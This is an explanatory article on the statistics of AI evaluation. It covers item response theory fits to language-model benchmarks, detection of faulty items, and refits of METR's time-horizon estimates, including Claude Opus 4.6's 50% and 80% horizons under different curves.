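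In *Parameter Recovery with Marginal Maximum Likelihood and Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation* (2018), another psychometric simulation, ability estimates had larger errors when the true abilities were skewed than when they followed a bell curve or were evenly spread, even in a large sample of 500 test-takers. Related AI systems also add less information than independent ones, as Land and Bikel acknowledge about their 114 systems.

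### 18,000 simulated conditions

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well the usual methods work on such data. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks for language models, generated passes and fails under three common item response models, and compared four ways of recovering the parameters across 18,000 simulation conditions.

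Two of the four methods are classical. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities, and Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long series of parameter sets in which more probable sets appear more often. The other two methods suit larger datasets. Variational inference avoids slow sampling by adjusting a simpler distribution until it is close to the one that Markov chain Monte Carlo samples from. A neural method trains one network on the AI systems and another on the items.

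Jiang and colleagues found that classical methods can become computationally infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that do scale can give unreliable rankings and item characteristics when there are few AI systems or when their abilities don't follow a bell curve.

Jiang and colleagues also examined predicted scores, but they warn mainly about rankings and items. Total scores should be easier to predict, because overestimates and underestimates of thousands of item difficulties largely cancel out. This doesn't help when estimating how hard one particular item is or how steep its curve is.

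Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, cites their warning that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well, and follows their advice to check each analysis by simulation. The analyst treats the fitted parameters as the truth, generates new results from them for the same number of AI systems and items, fits the statistical model to those results, and measures how far the new estimates are from the original values. This is more useful than a universal minimum sample size, because the number needed depends on the slopes, the spread of abilities and the number of missing results. The simulation still shows a best case, because its data satisfy every assumption of the statistical model, including local independence. Hardy and colleagues found that real leaderboard items violate that assumption.

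Bulut's own simulation is consistent with the warning about 30 test-takers, despite its high correlations. He simulated leaderboards with 15 language models and six scaffolds, in which 27 or 54 of the 90 possible pairs attempted 200 or 500 tasks. The estimated abilities correlated at 0.99 with the true ones, and the estimated difficulties at 0.96. Because the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5, a correlation of 0.96 still leaves a typical error of about 0.4, close to the table's figure for an average item and 30 test-takers. Bulut also used a form of Rasch's model to both generate and fit the data, so there were no slopes to estimate. A few dozen AI systems are therefore enough to put tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty, but the 50% point of any one task remains uncertain.

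### Twelve AI systems and 41,871 items

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a neural method of the kind that Jiang and colleagues tested, and applied it to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. They tested eight strong AI systems and four weaker ones, which they added because strong systems alone pass most items. They fitted the four-parameter model, so they estimated each item's slope, difficulty, floor and ceiling from at most 12 results.

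The method of Zhou, Huang and colleagues predicted 80% of held-out results correctly, compared with at most 72% when conventional methods fitted the same formula. To test the rankings, they split the held-out data in two and ranked the 12 systems on each part. Their method gave the same order both times. Three of the four conventional methods reversed only one of the 66 pairs of systems, and the fourth reversed three. This test does little to show which method is best, since 12 systems with widely different abilities are easy to rank.

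They also refitted the items on random subsets of the benchmarks. The new difficulties correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with the original ones, and the new slopes at 0.74 to 0.82. All the subsets used the same 12 systems, so these figures don't show whether 12 others would have produced similar curves.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a more direct check. The researchers estimated item difficulties on 15 benchmarks from the results of 12 AI systems, then estimated them again with each system left out in turn. The average correlation with the original difficulties was at least 0.97 on every benchmark. A high correlation is expected, however, because each new estimate uses 11 of the same 12 systems. Even if every result were a coin flip and the items did not differ in difficulty, the number of passes among 12 systems would correlate at 0.96 with the number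 among 11 of them. The check shows that no single system dominates the estimates, but it can't show that they are accurate. Estimating the difficulties from two separate groups of systems would be a better test.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues' conclusions about whole benchmarks are more secure than their conclusions about single items. They found that many items are too easy to separate the best systems, which is plausible from the raw pass rates alone. Their interpretation of unusually high floors as possible signs of contamination is less certain, because an item's floor depends mostly on the four weak systems. An item that two or three of them happened to pass could look contaminated.

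Their comparison with human preferences shows how clustered abilities affect item selection. They ranked AI systems by their scores on 1,000 selected items and compared the result with rankings from two public sites where people vote on answers. When they picked the items with the steepest curves, all the strong systems got practically the same score. Those items apparently had their 50% points in the gap between the weak and strong systems, so they could only separate the two groups. Picking items by information worked much better. Among the strong systems, the rank correlation with human preferences (Kendall's τ) was 0.90, compared with 0.24 for all the items. Both coefficients would fit a group of seven systems, where they would mean that one of the 21 pairs was in the wrong order instead of eight. The improvement is large, but the sample is very small, and the item parameters came partly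 from the same systems that the selected items then ranked.

### Predicting a full score from a short test

Item response theory has a better record at predicting scores. In 2024, tinyBenchmarks used it to estimate scores on full benchmarks from about a hundred items. In 2025, Fluid Benchmarking added adaptive selection, which, according to Bulut, made the results less variable and more valid. More recent work has turned to agents, whose tasks are expensive to run. In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) describes a method that cuts the cost by 44 to 70% by testing agents only on tasks with pass rates between 30 and 70%.

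A convincing test of such methods keeps some AI systems out of the fit. On their safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the item parameters from one group of systems, used those parameters to choose the short test, and then predicted the full scores of other systems. They also drew 100 random sets of items of each size for comparison, because random samples often predict a total score quite well too.

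On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut replayed an adaptive test for 166 combinations of language model and scaffold. After 25 of the 500 tasks, the estimated abilities correlated at 0.98 with those from all the tasks. Under Rasch's model, 25 tasks with a 50% chance of success give a standard error of 0.4. This is small compared with the standard deviation of abilities on this leaderboard, about 1.8, so the errors change the overall order very little. But an error of 0.4 is enough to change the estimated chance of success on a task from 50% to 60%, so a test this short can separate strong agents from weak ones, but not two neighbours on the leaderboard.

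Predictions should also beat simple alternatives. Bulut predicted scores for 36 combinations of a language model and a scaffold that had each appeared in the data, but never together. His statistical model was off by 7.4 percentage points on average, slightly more than the 7.2 points from averaging the same language model's other runs.

Accurate predictions show that the items overlap enough for a few to stand in for the rest, but they don't show what the items measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) fitted several statistical models to leaderboard results and found that the main "capability" in the usual ones was largely a proxy for a language model's parameter count. Larger language models tend to do better on most benchmarks, so an estimate of size can predict scores without identifying a specific skill such as mathematical reasoning.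 A statistical model that treated size as an influence on capabilities, but separate from them, predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately.

Contamination can produce the same kind of overlap, because an AI system that has memorised a benchmark will do well on both the short test and the full one. A short test also reproduces the effect of errors in the full benchmark, such as an answer key that is wrong on 5% of items, and it does so more closely the better it predicts the official score. Predictions may also hold only under the conditions of the original runs. Bulut cites a study of agents in which rankings from a subset of tasks still held when the scaffold changed, but the predicted scores did not.

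### Finding faulty items

The same statistics can identify faulty questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarising an AI system by its average score. If that average contains everything the results reveal about ability, and local independence holds, then Rasch's model must be correct and every item's curve must rise. The covariance between the results on two items, taken across AI systems, is then

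Cov(result 1, result 2) = Cov(P₁, P₂)

Since P₁ and P₂ both rise with ability, this can't be negative. An item that correlates negatively with the others, or with the total score, therefore breaks the assumption and should be examined.

Truong and colleagues calculated three statistics of this kind for nine benchmarks, and experts reviewed the items with the most suspicious values. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the flagged items had clear flaws, such as ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key or faulty grading of correct answers. For comparison, earlier reviewers had judged 88 of 997 GSM8K questions invalid, so checking questions at random would find a flaw about 9% of the time. None of the three statistics found all 88 invalid questions on its own.

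Land and Bikel, who compare a fit with a ceiling of 1 to a fit with a ceiling of 0, also tested how many AI systems the method needs. The table shows how many of the 100 most suspicious items were mislabelled, according to their AI-made reference labels. The last column is for a simpler method, which counts how many of the ten ablest systems disagree with the answer key:

| AI systems | Ceiling comparison | Simple disagreement |
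|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With 15 systems, the elaborate method is no better than counting, but both still work well. Finding faults takes fewer test-takers than estimating difficulties because the analyst only needs to know whether a curve rises or falls, not where it crosses 50%.

A faulty item's effect on the fit depends on the statistical model. Suppose the answer key for a four-option question is wrong. Weak systems guess and match the key 25% of the time, while strong systems usually know the right answer and match the key only 5% of the time. The Rasch model has to fit a rising curve of fixed slope to an overall pass rate of about 15%, so it gives the item a difficulty of about 2. The item then looks hard but valid, so an adaptive test would select it for the most capable systems. A two-parameter model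 that allows only rising curves would make this one almost flat. With a slope of 0.1, the 50% point would be at about 17, far above any AI system's ability. That number is meaningless, but it barely affects the ability estimates because the model gives such a flat item almost no weight.

Even the four-parameter model can miss the fault if the program fits all the parameters freely. In an example from Land and Bikel, the free fit gave a mislabelled item a ceiling of 0.73, which would not look especially suspicious, so they fix the ceiling instead.

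Faulty items matter most near the top of the scale, where the best systems pass nearly all the valid items and the faulty ones therefore affect their ranking. Truong and colleagues report that, of the systems tested on GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score before the benchmark was revised and the second-highest afterwards. They regard the statistics as a guide for reviewers, not a reason to delete items automatically. A valid question can also have a falling curve, for instance when weak systems guess and stronger ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer.

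### Ability and accuracy as definitions of capability

Correcting the items doesn't settle what "more capable" should mean. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that accuracy and IRT ability are two different theories of capability. They point out that systems with equal accuracy can differ in ability when the item slopes are unequal.

Accuracy and estimated ability can even rank two systems in opposite orders. Suppose that five tasks have slopes of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 2. System X passes the first three and system Y passes the last two. X has the higher accuracy, at 60% to Y's 40%, but Y has the higher estimated ability, because the estimate depends on the sum of the slopes of the passed tasks, which is 1.5 for X and 4 for Y. This weighting makes sense if the aim is to estimate a common trait, because steep items provide more information about it. It makes less sense for an office that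 needs all five tasks done, because a slope measures how sharply a task separates AI systems, not how much the task matters.

The two definitions often nearly agree when every system takes the same test. On SWE-bench Verified, the two-parameter model fitted better than the Rasch model, but the two models' ability estimates correlated at 0.995. When every system has a result on every item, the Rasch model ranks systems in the same order as accuracy does, so unequal slopes could have changed little except the order of systems with similar accuracy.

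Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state which definition they use, and do not say that accuracy is the better one. Another definition they describe is a list of separate skills, where an AI system passes an item only if it has every skill the item requires. They also object that both accuracy and IRT treat unexplained failures as random noise, when AI systems often fail systematically because of a prompt's wording or a question's format.

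### When AI systems take different tests

Accuracy is misleading when AI systems have taken different items. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) gives this as a reason to use IRT, which can directly compare results from different sets of items. Kang illustrates the problem with two systems. One has an ability of 2 and takes only items of difficulty 1, and the other has an ability of −0.5 and takes only items of difficulty −1.5. With a slope of 1, both pass 73% of their items, although their abilities differ by 2.5. IRT can tell them apart if other systems have taken both sets, because their results show which set is harder.

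Kang tested this in a simulation with ten systems and ten items, varying the share of missing results from 0 to 70% and the gap between the easiest and hardest items from 0.5 to 5. For each of the 150 combinations, he generated 15 datasets in which the missing results depended on difficulty, so that some systems took mostly easy items and others mostly hard ones. In the worst case, the ranking by average score had a correlation of 0.24 with the true ranking, while the correlation for IRT never fell below 0.993. When results were missing at random, the lowest correlation for average scores was 0.77. In a separate simulation in which every system took every item, both methods recovered the ranking perfectly.

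These results do not conflict with the warnings of Jiang and colleagues, because Kang had far more results per item. Each system attempted each item 100 times, so even with 70% of the system-item pairs missing, an item had about 300 results, compared with at most 12 for Zhou, Huang and colleagues. Kang also generated the data from the same two-parameter model that he then fitted, which he acknowledges favours IRT. He shows convincingly that averages can fail badly, but he does not show that IRT would reach 0.993 on a real leaderboard.

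How well IRT handles missing results also depends on why they are missing. If a developer tests a system only on easy benchmarks, IRT can correct for this as long as other systems have taken both easy and hard ones. It can't fully correct for a developer who runs many benchmarks and publishes only those on which the system did unexpectedly well, because the missing results would have lowered the estimate. Kang warns that such patterns may bias the ability estimates.

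Agent leaderboards also make it hard to separate the language model's contribution from the scaffold's, because each entry combines the two. Of the 111 language models in Bulut's SWE-bench data, 93 appeared with only one scaffold. Across all entries, Bulut estimated that the language model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability and the scaffold for 38%, but he distrusts this split because, for most entries, it was determined by the prior assumptions rather than the data. Among the 35 entries with enough overlap between language models and scaffolds to separate the two, the shares were 81% and 14%, though the 95% interval for the language model's share is wide, from 54% to 93%.

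## Fitting the same data with other curves

Outside simulations, nobody knows the true 50% horizon of an AI system, but METR publishes the results of its runs, and others have fitted many different curves to them. These refits mostly use the same passes and fails, so differences between their horizons usually come from the choice of curve. A horizon that several refits agree on could still be wrong, because they also share METR's tasks and most of its human completion times.

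### A penalty that made curves too flat

Alexander Barry's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which METR published in March 2026, begins by describing a mistake that METR had just corrected. Until 3 March, the fitting program subtracted a penalty proportional to β², the square of the slope, from the quantity it maximised. Statisticians use such penalties, known as regularization, to keep estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. Here the penalty made every success curve slightly too flat.

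A flatter curve still has to match the AI system's overall pass rate, so it pivots around the middle of the data. A strong system passes most of the suite, so its 50% point is to the right of the pivot, and flattening the curve moves it further right. A weak system's 50% point is to the left of the pivot and moves further left. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, changed those of earlier systems less, and generally raised the 80% horizons.

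### How failures on short tasks change the estimate for long ones

AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. Barry tested how much these failures matter by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The horizon formula implies that the slope β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.95.

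The fitting program finds the curve that makes the observed results most probable, and one unexpected failure can make the results very improbable under a given curve. Suppose an AI system passes nine of ten runs on short tasks. A curve that predicts 90% success gives these results a log-likelihood of −3.25, while one that predicts 99.9% gives −6.92, which is 3.67 lower. In the middle of the curve, an error of about the same number of percentage points lowers the log-likelihood far less. If the system passes five of ten runs, a curve that predicts 60% gives a log-likelihood only 0.20 lower than one that predicts 50%. The program therefore selects a curve that fits worse in the middle if this keeps its predictions for short tasks from being too high.

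With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the formula predicts that Claude Opus 4.6 fails 1.9% of one-minute tasks. With a nine-hour horizon and a slope of 0.95, it predicts 0.25%. The first curve fits failures on short tasks better, and its horizon is three hours longer. Only Claude Opus 4.6 showed a large reduction in this test. It was the system closest to the end of the suite, which has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the right-hand side of the curve.

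### Eleven alternatives

Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a 0.5% chance of failure. The 0.995 is the ceiling of the four-parameter model, fixed in advance. Another replaces the logistic curve with a Cauchy curve, which approaches 0 and 100% much more slowly and so assigns a higher probability to failures on easy tasks. Others minimise the squared difference between predicted and observed success rates, which limits the penalty for any single error. Four methods assume very little about the curve's shape. The simplest of these averages the results on all tasks within a factor of two of a given human time.

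Reasonable methods gave time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. Estimates for other AI systems generally varied less. METR's standard curve gave results towards one end of the range, since most alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizons, by up to 100%.

Barry compared the curves on unseen data by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the missing results. A logistic curve with one slope for all AI systems predicted best. Letting each system have its own slope apparently added more noise than information. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, about a fifth by Barry's figures, so a chart of 80% horizons would add no information to a chart of 50% horizons.

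The common slope also gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours instead of 12. The common slope's better predictions on held-out tasks are a reason to prefer the lower figure, but not a strong one, because most of those tasks are much shorter than eight hours. The test mainly shows which curve is best for short and medium tasks.

The choice of tasks can affect a system's horizon more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, and when Barry left those tasks out, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other systems' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Removing four machine learning research problems from RE-Bench caused nearly all of the drop. Claude Opus 4.5, the previous version, passed 0 to 50% of its runs on each problem, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 86 to 100%.

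Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate because Claude Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimisation problems of this kind. If so, the 12-hour figure partly measures how many optimisation problems METR happened to include. Two other changes, ignoring the family weights and dropping the single-step tasks, each altered the horizons by less than 10%.

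### Errors in the human times

All these fits treat the human times as exact. Barry compared people who had completed the same task and estimated that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of the task's true time. Where METR had both an estimate and a measured time, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example in which METR's dataset put the easy version of the contributor's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

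Such errors affect the two horizons differently. If some two-hour tasks are listed at six hours and some six-hour tasks at two, the curve of success against listed time flattens, which lowers the 80% horizon. The tasks with the longest listed times are also disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated, so passing them makes an AI system look more capable than it is.

Capping the listed task times at eight hours, a crude correction, lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Barry also used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). He added random errors to the human times and refitted the curve, repeating this 200 times for each of several amounts of error. He then plotted the horizon against the added error and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no error.

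The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, in hours. The uncorrected figures follow from the percentage changes that Barry reports.

| Curve | Uncorrected | Corrected for errors in human times | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
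| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

After the correction, the four curves differ by about 15% instead of more than 40%, which suggests that much of their disagreement came from their different sensitivity to errors in the human times. But the corrected values could easily all be wrong together. Adding as much error as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Barry does not rule out a true reduction in the horizon of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

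SIMEX also assumes that each task has a true time and that the listed time scatters around it. This is reasonable when the listed time comes from one person who happened to be fast or slow. Experts' estimates may show the opposite pattern, called Berkson error, in which the true times scatter around the listed time. This would happen if experts listed eight hours for every task that looked like a day's work. The tasks listed as longest would then not be overestimated on average. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) used the same noise model to correct a different quantity calculated from METR's data, and warned that SIMEX would correct too much if the errors were Berkson errors. The same concern applies to horizons, because METR estimated most of the longest tasks' times instead of measuring them.

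Zhao also found that the source of the human times can change a conclusion. He used repeated runs to test whether failures become disproportionately likely as tasks get longer. He found evidence of this for nine of ten leading AI systems when he used all the tasks in the enlarged suite, but for none of them when he used only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The smaller number of tasks in the second test may explain part of the difference.

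Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis, while SIMEX lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. If the two effects multiplied, applying both would leave its horizon 6 to 18% below the original estimate. Nobody has estimated them together, so there is no good reason to treat either corrected figure as the true horizon.

### Difficulty that barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes

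METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. In January, METR (2026) suggested using a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, instead. Barry later tried fitting a separate spline to each AI system, but this did not improve predictions. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted one spline to the results of all 26 systems on the 228 tasks:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

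Here α is the ability of an AI system on a log-odds scale, and f is the spline, which converts human time t into difficulty. The spline can curve but never decreases as t increases. All the systems share f and the slope β, so each system's results help estimate how difficulty depends on human time.

Nguyen and Fithian's second model also lets tasks of the same human time differ in difficulty:

difficulty of a task = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

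Statisticians call this an explanatory IRT model because it uses known features of the items, here human time and task family, to explain their difficulty. The family and task effects follow bell curves whose widths can change with human time.

To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, two of which use only the horizons. At the 50% horizon, for example, an error is a failure on a shorter task or a success on a longer one. Both new models scored better on all 12 measures than the logistic curve with a common slope, which had scored better than METR's original method on 11. But for most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

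The main finding is that f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On METR's suite, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take a few minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take.

A flat stretch makes the horizon very sensitive to small gains in ability. Suppose that the log-odds of success fall by 0.3 between three and 30 minutes, and by 2 between 30 minutes and five hours. Three AI systems would then have these success rates:

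| 50% horizon | 3-minute tasks | 30-minute tasks | 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 43% | 9% |
| 30 minutes | 57% | 50% | 12% |
| 5 hours | 91% | 88% | 50% |

Both steps multiply the horizon by ten. The first raises success by at most seven points, while the second raises it by at least 34 points at every length shown. The numbers are invented, but Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in the real data. An AI system with a 15-minute horizon and one with a four-minute horizon differed much less than the chart suggests.

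Refitting the data with other curves mostly affects AI systems of the GPT-4 generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new 50% horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the new curves nearly match the logistic one, so there is little reason to change recent horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability estimates from their second model without converting them into time. After they stretched and shifted the scale to match, these estimates agreed almost perfectly with the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). The horizons from their own model agreed with METR's less closely. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of the length of tasks that AI systems can do. Readers can use the chart as it is to judge whether one system is much more capable than another, but the observed success rate on 20-minute tasks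 is a better measure of how an older system did on them.

The spline cannot show what happens beyond the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily past 30 hours. Another flat stretch there would make future horizons jump, and another steep one would make them stall. Nguyen and Fithian also assume that the tasks represent real software work and that the human times are well measured.

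### A typical task and a random one

Because tasks that take humans the same time vary in difficulty, a success rate for "two-hour tasks" can mean either the chance of success on a two-hour task of average difficulty or the chance on a two-hour task drawn at random. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that the difference is large at the 80% success level and that METR had reported the more flattering figure.

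A simple example shows why the two differ. Suppose that a third of the tasks of any length have average difficulty, a third are as hard as tasks ten times longer, and a third are as easy as tasks ten times shorter. An AI system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours on the average ones, with a slope of 1:

| Human time | Easy tasks | Typical tasks | Hard tasks | Random task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 99% | 91% | 50% | 80% |
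| 3 hours | 98% | 80% | 29% | 69% |
| 12 hours | 91% | 50% | 9% | 50% |
| 120 hours | 50% | 9% | 1% | 20% |

At 12 hours, the easy tasks raise the average exactly as much as the hard ones lower it, so the 50% horizon is the same for a typical task and a random one. At three hours, the system passes 80% of typical tasks. Its success rate is 18 points higher on the easy tasks, at 98%, but 51 points lower on the hard ones, so the average is 69%. The success rate on a random task reaches 80% only when the human time falls to 1.2 hours.

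Averaging over tasks flattens the curve. Every kind of task in the example has a slope of 1, but a logistic curve through 50% at 12 hours and 80% at 1.2 hours has a slope of 0.6. METR's method gives roughly the same 50% and 80% times for Claude Opus 4.6. Its shallow slope may therefore partly reflect variation among tasks of the same length, and not only a gradual decline in its success on each kind of task as length increases.

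Moss fitted a Bayesian version of Birnbaum's two-parameter model to METR's enlarged suite. Each task has its own slope, and its difficulty is a straight-line function of log human time plus a random part. He estimated that one standard deviation of the random part is worth a factor of 4.7 in human time. A two-hour task that is harder than average by this amount is as difficult as a typical task of more than nine hours. The 80% horizons, in minutes, came out as follows:

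| AI system | METR | Moss, typical task | Moss, random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 21 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 110 | 5 |

Moss concluded that METR's figures overstate current capability at 80% success roughly tenfold. A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to measuring success on a random task. The regression uses every run on every task of a given length and never calculates an average difficulty for that length, so the slope already reflects the spread in difficulty, as in the 12-hour example. Moss accepted that he was wrong to say METR measured typical tasks. He still doubted that a plain logistic fit measures success on a random task properly, since it does not explicitly average over the random part.

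Moss also updated the post to use all the data from the enlarged suite, including results for GPT-5.2, and added appendices on older AI systems and on success curves for typical and random tasks. The post's summary still contains the order-of-magnitude claim.

The evidence favours METR on the size of the gap. Barry's local regression, which averages results on tasks of similar length and assumes no particular spread, gave Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, compared with about 70 from the logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian's second model explicitly averages over differences in difficulty, and its curves for the strongest systems were close to the logistic ones.

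The spread Moss estimated also seems too small to explain his results. If the spread follows a bell curve, it could make the 80% horizon for a random task at most about 3.7 times shorter than for a typical one, and only if every task's curve were a vertical step. The gaps he found are 22-fold for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26-fold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some tasks may have had very flat curves, which would keep the average success rate below 80% even at short human times.

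A statistician who works with METR offered another explanation, which is that Moss uses a single spread for all tasks and so treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The statistician had built a similar Bayesian model that handled timed and estimated tasks separately. For recent leading systems, its random-task 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, so two careful models of the same kind moved the 80% horizon in opposite directions. The distinction between typical and random tasks still matters, and the random task is the relevant one for someone who does not know in advance how hard a job will be.

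### Few tasks near the 50% point

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by shash42, pointed out that METR's first suite had only 14 tasks that took people one to four hours. Horizons had been in or near that range for most of 2025. If results on those tasks were pass-or-fail and independent, the success rate on them would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With a slope of 0.9 and no other data, the 95% interval for the horizon would run from about a third of the estimate to about three times it.

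METR's intervals were usually narrower than this because the logistic curve also uses results on shorter and longer tasks. Using those results makes the estimate more precise only if the curve has the right shape, and it means that failures on one-minute tasks can move a 12-hour horizon. Adding tasks makes the estimate depend less on the curve's shape. When METR doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

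Changing the definition of the horizon can change even its growth rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits one logistic curve to people's results and one to an AI system's, and defines the horizon as the task length, in human time, at which the two curves cross, rather than the length at which the AI system reaches a fixed success rate. On tasks shorter than this horizon, the AI system is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

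The faster growth is largely a matter of geometry. When two curves have similar slopes, a small shift in one moves the crossing a long way. If the slopes stay constant, the logarithm of the crossing time grows faster than that of the AI system's 50% horizon by a factor of

β(AI) / (β(AI) − β(people))

With slopes of 0.9 for the AI system and 0.65 for people, the factor is 3.6, the ratio of 6.8 months to 1.9 months. If the two slopes became equal, the curves would never cross. The measure answers a reasonable question, but its short doubling time is not evidence that AI systems are improving faster than METR found. The measure also relies on human results, and people often failed METR's tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

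### Growth is more certain than any single horizon

Of the results, the growth rate of the 50% horizon changes least in the refits. Moss's model, which estimates ability and growth together, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1) if growth is exponential. METR's estimate for AI systems released since 2023 is the same. ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times hardly affected the doubling time.

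The doubling time is stable because horizons have grown so much. They rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or about 7.7 doublings. Barry's correction for errors in the human times cuts the 12 hours to 7.6, which removes about 0.65 of a doubling. If GPT-4's horizon stayed the same, the correction would lengthen the average doubling time by only 9%.

Comparisons over a few months are much less reliable. Cotra noted that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon rose from about five hours to 12 between the two models, a 2.4-fold increase. On private tasks alone, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 7.2 hours, so the increase was only 1.4-fold if Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on those tasks was still near five hours. An apparent acceleration between two releases can therefore depend on a few tasks.

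Moss fitted four shapes of growth in ability to METR's data: a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon, two curves that can accelerate, and one that levels off. They fit about equally well but give different forecasts of when the 50% horizon will reach 125 years, a level that Moss links to forecasts of fully automated programming. The straight line reaches it in mid-2032 on average, and one of the accelerating curves, a quadratic, reaches it in late 2029. The curve that levels off almost never reaches it. Using the 80% horizon for a random task instead of a typical one delays the date by 20 months for the straight line and 10 months for the quadratic. Moss finds a large gap between these two horizons, but it affects the forecasts less than the shape of growth does.

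The ranking of AI systems is also fairly robust to the choice of curve when their abilities are far apart. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems and compared the results with those from a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time a human takes. The two gave closely matching rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

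Refits of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon range from about 5 to 12 hours, and the lowest values are at the bottom of METR's 95% interval. Corrections that lower the estimate have been studied more than those that might raise it, so the true figure may not be near the middle of that range. It is safe to say that the system could do about half of METR's software tasks that take humans several hours. The 80% horizon is only one or two hours. It is less certain relative to its size than the 50% horizon, even though the suite has many tasks of about that length.

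## Why high success rates cannot be read off the curve

The refits put Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at one or two hours. Its 99% horizon is far less certain. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope β of 0.6, METR's logistic formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. If the AI system instead has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, the same 50% horizon implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, 30 times as long.

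The five curves in this table all cross 50% at 12 hours. The constant-hazard and Weibull curves come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Logistic, slope 1 | 3 hours | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 1.2 hours | 20 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
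| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.49 | 1.2 hours | 8 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

The logistic curve with slope 0.6 and the Weibull curve with shape 0.49 agree at both 50% and 80%, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of more than 2.5 and their 99.9% horizons by a factor of six. The smallest entries have no practical meaning, since no task takes a person 0.07 seconds.

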